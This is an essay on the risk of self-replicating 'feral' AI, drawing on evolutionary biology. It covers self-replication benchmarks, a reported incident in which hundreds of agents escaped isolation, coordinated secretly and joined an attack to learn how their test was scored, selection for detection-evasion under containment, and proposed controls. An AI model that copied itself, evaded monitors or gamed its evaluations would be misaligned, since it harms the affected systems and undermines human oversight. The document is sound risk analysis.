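The commentary *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* argues that computers cannot evolve into humanity's successors unless they learn to replicate without human help and keep getting better at it. This seems right about replacing people altogether, since somebody has to make the chips and generate the electricity. But a feral AI could do great harm while still depending on machines that people maintain, just as influenza does harm while depending on cells it cannot build.

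The same distinction helps to reconcile two statements by Müller and colleagues. In their April paper, they concede that known agents cannot fully replicate themselves and that people still provide the maintenance, according to The Brighter Side of News. In their July reply, they say that current systems "have already achieved self-replication". Both statements can be true if the first covers everything a copy needs to keep running and the second covers only making the copy.

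### Danger without human-level intelligence

Much of the debate about AI risk concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks. Müller and colleagues call this an arbitrary threshold. They think a more important one may be the level of complexity at which AI systems can evolve to become even more complex, and AI might reach that level before AGI.

Rabies shows that a very simple replicator can manipulate a much more intelligent creature. The virus has only five genes, but it can make an infected animal aggressive and fill its saliva with virus, so that the animal spreads the infection by biting. This manipulation has limits, since rabies almost never passes from one person to another, and many countries have nearly eliminated human deaths by vaccinating dogs. The virus evolved this ability over a long time in mammals. A language model has a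 shorter route to manipulation, because it is trained on a great deal of human persuasion before it first copies itself.

Müller and colleagues also argue that the danger doesn't depend on special circumstances, because people and AI share resources. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they expect that an efficient self-replicator will "sooner or later" divert resources that people need to survive. It would not have to be hostile to do so. The researchers' precedent is cyanobacteria, microbes that released oxygen as waste and made much of the early Earth uninhabitable for older forms of life.

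A feral program would first compete for computing power, so it would first harm hospitals, banks and other users of the machines it occupied. To take much electricity away from homes, it would need new data centres, which people would have to build. Unlike the organisms alive when cyanobacteria changed the atmosphere over millions of years, people could notice the problem and respond long before the program used up anything vital, unless they depended on it or could not find it.

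Robots could need even less intelligence than software to be dangerous. *Robot Evolution* argues that evolving robots with the intelligence of animals could do significant harm because they have bodies, and that simple robots could cooperate as ants and wasps do. However, software is the more immediate concern, because a program needs only a suitable computer to reproduce, while a robot needs parts and a factory.

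### How containment can select for escape

Müller and colleagues expect attempts to control evolving AI to backfire, as widespread use of antibiotics does. Unless the control is "100% efficient", it will favour variants that can get round it.

Suppose a feral program has 1,000,000 ordinary copies and ten that are good at avoiding detection. Defenders run a sweep that deletes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only 10 per cent of the evasive ones. Each surviving copy multiplies into ten before the next sweep.

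| Sweeps so far | Ordinary copies | Evasive copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 1,000,010 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 90 | 100,090 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 810 | 10,810 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 7,290 | 8,290 |
| 4 | 100 | 65,610 | 65,710 |
| 5 | 10 | 590,490 | 590,500 |

The total falls by more than 99 per cent over three rounds, so the defenders appear to be winning. By then, however, most of the remaining copies are evasive, and the same sweeps no longer work. The sweeps still help, because without them the ordinary copies would have multiplied to 100 billion, given enough machines. Imperfect containment can therefore delay a feral population while making the survivors harder to remove.

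The result depends heavily on the ten evasive copies. Without them, the ordinary copies would have made only about 100,000 new copies before dying out. If each new copy had a one-in-a-million chance of being evasive, there would be about a 10 per cent chance of at least one evasive copy appearing. If the chance were one in 10,000, at least one would almost certainly appear. Defenders are therefore most likely to succeed if they act early, while the population is small, and if the programs' copies rarely vary.

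Smallpox supports this more hopeful view, because people eradicated it even though vaccination never reached everyone. But the virus had no animal hosts and never evolved a way around the vaccine, whereas a feral AI would have many places to hide. It might also change much faster than a virus, because it would not depend on chance mutations. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks compares this to horizontal inheritance among bacteria. An AI could work out what it needs to survive, then find the code online.

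Defenders could use several controls at once, as doctors combine drugs to treat HIV. If each of three independent controls misses one copy in 100, only one copy in a million gets past all three. But the controls may not be independent against an agent that plans. For example, it might get past all three by stealing an administrator's password.

*How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent* reports that decades of experience have led farmers to believe pesticides keep working longer if they contain pests rather than try to eradicate them. The surviving ordinary pests compete with the resistant ones and hold them back. The paper finds that containment could sometimes help patients too, although in other cases the usual aggressive treatment takes longer to fail. *Stackelberg evolutionary game theory* similarly suggests that, for diseases such as HIV, it may be better to stabilise an infection if medicine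 cannot cure it.

Leaving feral AI agents running in the hope that they would crowd out worse ones would be a risky policy. Ordinary copies restrain evasive ones only if both need the same scarce machines, and a program that has just escaped would probably have plenty of machines to choose from. Few governments would knowingly take that risk, though it might become a last resort if eradication had already failed.

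### The comparison with malware

Boudry accepts that feral AI would be very hard to eliminate, for the reason Müller and colleagues give. He expects a lasting arms race rather than a collapse, and compares feral AI to computer viruses. A hacker who writes a new virus has an advantage for a while, but defenders update their software long before every computer is infected. This contest has lasted for decades without a truly catastrophic result, even though some viruses alter their own code to avoid detection.

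Defences against computer viruses have a reassuring record overall, but there have been serious failures. NotPetya, a malicious program that spread from Ukraine in 2017, disrupted shipping, hospitals and factories and did roughly $10 billion of damage within days. An evolving agent would also differ from a virus more than the comparison suggests. Most viruses hardly vary unless a person writes a new version, so defenders have mainly been competing with human programmers. An AI agent that could study its failures and rewrite itself would do the programmers' work on every machine it infected.

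Defenders would have AI too, and Boudry thinks docile systems will have to hunt down the feral ones. The defenders would have large advantages, since they own the data centres, can inspect them openly and can share what they learn. A hidden agent can use only the computing power it can take unnoticed. The defenders' advantages would shrink if they depended on so many AI agents that they could not tell which ones were authorised.

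In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry adds that parasites almost never kill off their host populations and that viruses often become less lethal over time. The first claim is subject to a selection effect, because biologists can't easily observe parasites that died out with their hosts. It also has exceptions, such as a fungus that infects amphibians and has apparently driven dozens of species to extinction, partly because it can survive on other species after one has gone.

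*Cooperation, competition and enforcement in transposon evolution* models transposons, pieces of DNA that copy themselves within an organism's genome. When each transposon copies only itself, faster copiers keep replacing slower ones and reduce their hosts' fitness until the host population dies out, along with the transposons. Selection does not preserve a resource just because the replicators will need it later. This is only a simulation, but it shows that dependence on people would not by itself make feral AI restrained.

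A virus may become milder only after it has killed many of its hosts. The myxoma virus, which Australia released in 1950 to control rabbits, at first killed nearly all those it infected and reduced the population by hundreds of millions within about two years. Less lethal strains then spread, and rabbits survived as a species. Most people would call a similar outcome for humans a catastrophe, even though it would fit Boudry's prediction of an arms race without a final victory.

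A reader of Boudry's first essay suggested a better reason for hope. Feral dogs descend from domestic ones and keep many of their traits, so they are more likely than wolves to be friendly. Feral AI would likewise begin with what its developers had taught it. An agent that still refused to deceive people after it escaped would be less dangerous, at least until someone retrained it or variants without that restraint produced more copies than it did.

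### How well AI systems can copy themselves

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of 20 kinds of task that test the skills an AI system would need to copy itself and keep the copies running. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20, or 9 of the 20 when only the hardest versions were counted. The models had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. The institute concluded that they posed no credible threat of self-replication yet but were improving quickly. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that December, it put the success rate of two leading models above 60 per cent, though it thought an attempt at self-replication was unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

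Müller and colleagues cite two other studies. In a 2025 preprint by Pan and colleagues, 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves, and some did so without being explicitly told to. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test of whether agents could break into deliberately vulnerable computers on a network and set up working copies of themselves there. A successful copy could then do the same to another computer.

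Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in 33 per cent of attempts, and the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B did so in 6 to 19 per cent. Success rates rose rapidly from one generation of models to the next, from 6 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4 to 81 per cent for Opus 4.6, and from zero for OpenAI's GPT-5 to 33 per cent for GPT-5.4.

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, however, were copying Qwen's weights, not their own. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models' weights on guarded servers, and an agent can run on a model without access to its weights. In evolutionary terms, Opus 4.6 produced offspring that inherited its instructions but not its abilities, so later copies would succeed only as often as Qwen does. For now, models with publicly available weights are the most able to reproduce fully, passing on both their instructions and their abilities.

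A rate of 33 per cent doesn't mean that such a program would spread on the internet. Epidemiologists ask how many new infections each case causes, and the same reasoning applies here. Let n be the number of computers that a copy tries before someone deletes it, v the share of them that are both insecure and powerful enough to run the model, and p the chance of success on a computer of that kind. The average number of new copies is

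R = n × v × p

The population grows only if R is above 1. In the experiment, every target computer was in effect suitable (v = 1), so a copy of Qwen3.6-27B would need to make slightly more than three attempts to reach that level. If only one computer in 1,000 were suitable, it would need to make about 3,000 attempts. Air and colleagues ran the model on a single A100, an expensive chip found mostly in data centres. The owners of these chips have good reason to notice if someone else is using them. Smaller models could run on far more computers, but they would probably succeed less often on each.

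None of these studies observed natural selection. The successful agents made copies as similar to themselves as possible, and nobody compared how well different variants spread. The copying does supply reproduction, a requirement for natural selection that had been missing. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the copying is "not yet a consequence of evolution", but say it makes the move to an ecosystem possible.

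### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed more clearly what agents might do outside a controlled test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, examined the records and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to find out how their test was scored.

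The incident showed that agents could leave their assigned environment and coordinate in large numbers without permission, and that people might be slow to notice. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). During a week's delay, a population of agents that doubled every day could grow more than a hundredfold.

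Opening many short-lived computing environments, as the agents did to avoid detection, only increases the number of agents at work, though one reader of *What Does AI Want?* saw it as replication. METR's figures on messages and participants don't show that any agent left successors, or that inherited differences affected how many it left.

The message board is the best place in the incident to look for signs of selection. If one agent posted a useful trick and others adopted it, the trick would have spread by horizontal inheritance even though no agent reproduced. Investigators could trace tactics through the messages to see whether the successful ones spread further and changed along the way. Even that would show evolution only in the tactics and not in the models. The attack would also have ended the agents' influence unless something they learned reached later agents, for example through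 training data.

### Would advanced AIs direct their own evolution?

If feral AIs became highly intelligent, they might design their successors deliberately instead of leaving their future to selection. This possibility supports Boudry and Friederich's view that a superintelligence would not tolerate unguided evolution. Such a system might keep its goals fixed for as long as it existed.

Current AI agents can't reproduce on their own very well. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that most loops in which an AI tries to improve itself level off quickly. If later loops succeed, a system could keep its descendants' goals from varying by checking every successor and rejecting any with altered goals. The selection term in the Price equation would then be zero for goals within that lineage. Selection would still act among rival lineages with different goals.

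Nick Bostrom made this case in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), an essay about a future in which people, uploaded minds and artificial minds compete. He contrasted agents that care about things such as art, humour and love with agents that devote everything to multiplying. Even if both kinds can plan and redesign themselves, the second will make up a growing share of the population, for the same reason as in Hendrycks's argument for fitness convergence.

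Suppose two equally large lineages can each double their resources every year if they reinvest everything. The first does, but the second spends a tenth of each year's gains on things it enjoys, so its resources grow by a factor of 1.9. The second lineage has about 7 per cent of the total after 50 years and less than 1 per cent after 100. It made no mistakes by its own standards, and better foresight would not help it unless it changed how it spent its resources.

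A patient planner could avoid this loss by reinvesting everything now and postponing whatever it enjoys until the competition ends, if it ever does. Selection would then not favour agents that value only growth, because agents with many different values would all behave the same way while they had to compete. This weakens the claim that rival self-designers would converge on one set of values, but people would still face agents that all gave priority to growth.

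Selection among agents that redesign themselves would weaken if one lineage became too dominant to have serious rivals, or if rival lineages agreed on limits and could enforce them. Selection could also be slow. If two lineages grow at nearly the same rate, one may take centuries to displace the other, and each may redesign itself many times before then.

### Removing the conditions for natural selection

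Natural selection needs a population that reproduces, with variation, heredity and differences in fitness. Removing any one of these would stop it, and the proposed remedies differ in which they try to remove.

Rana and Singh want regulators to find out first whether all the conditions are present. Their "evolvability risk assessment" would examine five properties of an AI agent and the software around it:

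- whether it can start new copies or instances
- whether memories, prompts, tools or code persist in later versions
- whether it can change them, for example by rewriting or merging
- whether rewards, markets or the need to avoid deletion favour some variants
- whether it can reach browsers, cloud computers, robots or other parts of the outside world

The proposal would also require developers of powerful agents to record lineages and meet specific conditions before release. No agent could obtain cloud computing by itself or deploy itself unsupervised, and developers would sign each variant so that they could later revoke it. The proposal cites Continual Harness, a system in which an agent improves its own prompt, skills and memory during a single continuous run, as a reason for urgency.

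The assessment covers a useful question that tests of a model's ability can miss. But a harmless office assistant might have all five properties if it starts helper agents, saves notes for them, edits its own instructions, receives ratings from staff and uses a browser. Regulators would need to know how much of each property is too much, and Rana and Singh don't give figures. An assessment would also miss anyone who didn't submit to it.

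The most direct remedy is to control reproduction. Müller and colleagues want people to approve every deployment of an AI system and every attempt by a system to host itself, under central control. This would remove the danger at its source, and would work best before any feral population existed, because imperfect controls would then have few escaped variants to select among. But a ban on publishing weights would not recall the models that are already public, and central control would give whoever exercised it great power over a technology that most people use.

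*Robot Evolution* proposes centralised reproduction for robots too. This is more practical for robots because a government can inspect a factory. *Embodied artificial evolution* recommends a kill switch for artificial organisms that operate in the open, but warns that evolution may find solutions that designers did not imagine. If some copies lost the switch, using it would delete the others and leave those copies without competitors.

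Limits on heredity are less drastic. Müller and colleagues propose treating variants of a model as genetic material, so that developers would have to record and review where they came from. This would include merged models and adapters, which are small files that change how a model behaves. If reviewers stopped developers from building on a deceptive model, its deceptiveness would have fewer ways to reach later models. But distillation, which trains a new model on an existing model's outputs, could still pass on the behavior without copying any files. Rules that slowed inheritance in general would also slow the spread of good safety techniques.

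Regulators could instead change which traits increase fitness. The PNAS paper recommends routine tests that penalize deception, along with licences, audits and staged releases. Competition would then benefit people, because companies would lose money by selling deceptive agents. This approach fails when the tests miss deception, and it has little effect on feral agents, which do not need licences or customers.

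Hendrycks suggests that cooperative AIs could form a coalition strong enough to restrain selfish ones. He calls it an AI Leviathan, after the sovereign that Thomas Hobbes thought people needed to escape a war of all against all. Selfish agents would be less fit because the coalition would act against them. But selection could also act inside the coalition. If policing took 5 per cent of each member's computing power, a member that secretly avoided the work would have more left for its own growth. The other members would have to catch such cheats, and people would have to trust a group of AIs powerful enough to overrule any other.

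In 2004, Bostrom proposed a remedy he calls a singleton, a single authority at the highest level of world order. It could be a democratic world government or something else, provided that no rival could defy it. It could forbid some kinds of agent, or tax them to support others, without falling behind a competitor that did neither. This would remove the pressure that makes careful developers fear careless ones. But governments would have to create the authority before feral AIs became too powerful to control, and they have struggled to agree on much smaller matters. If the authority chose badly, no independent country would be left to try something else.
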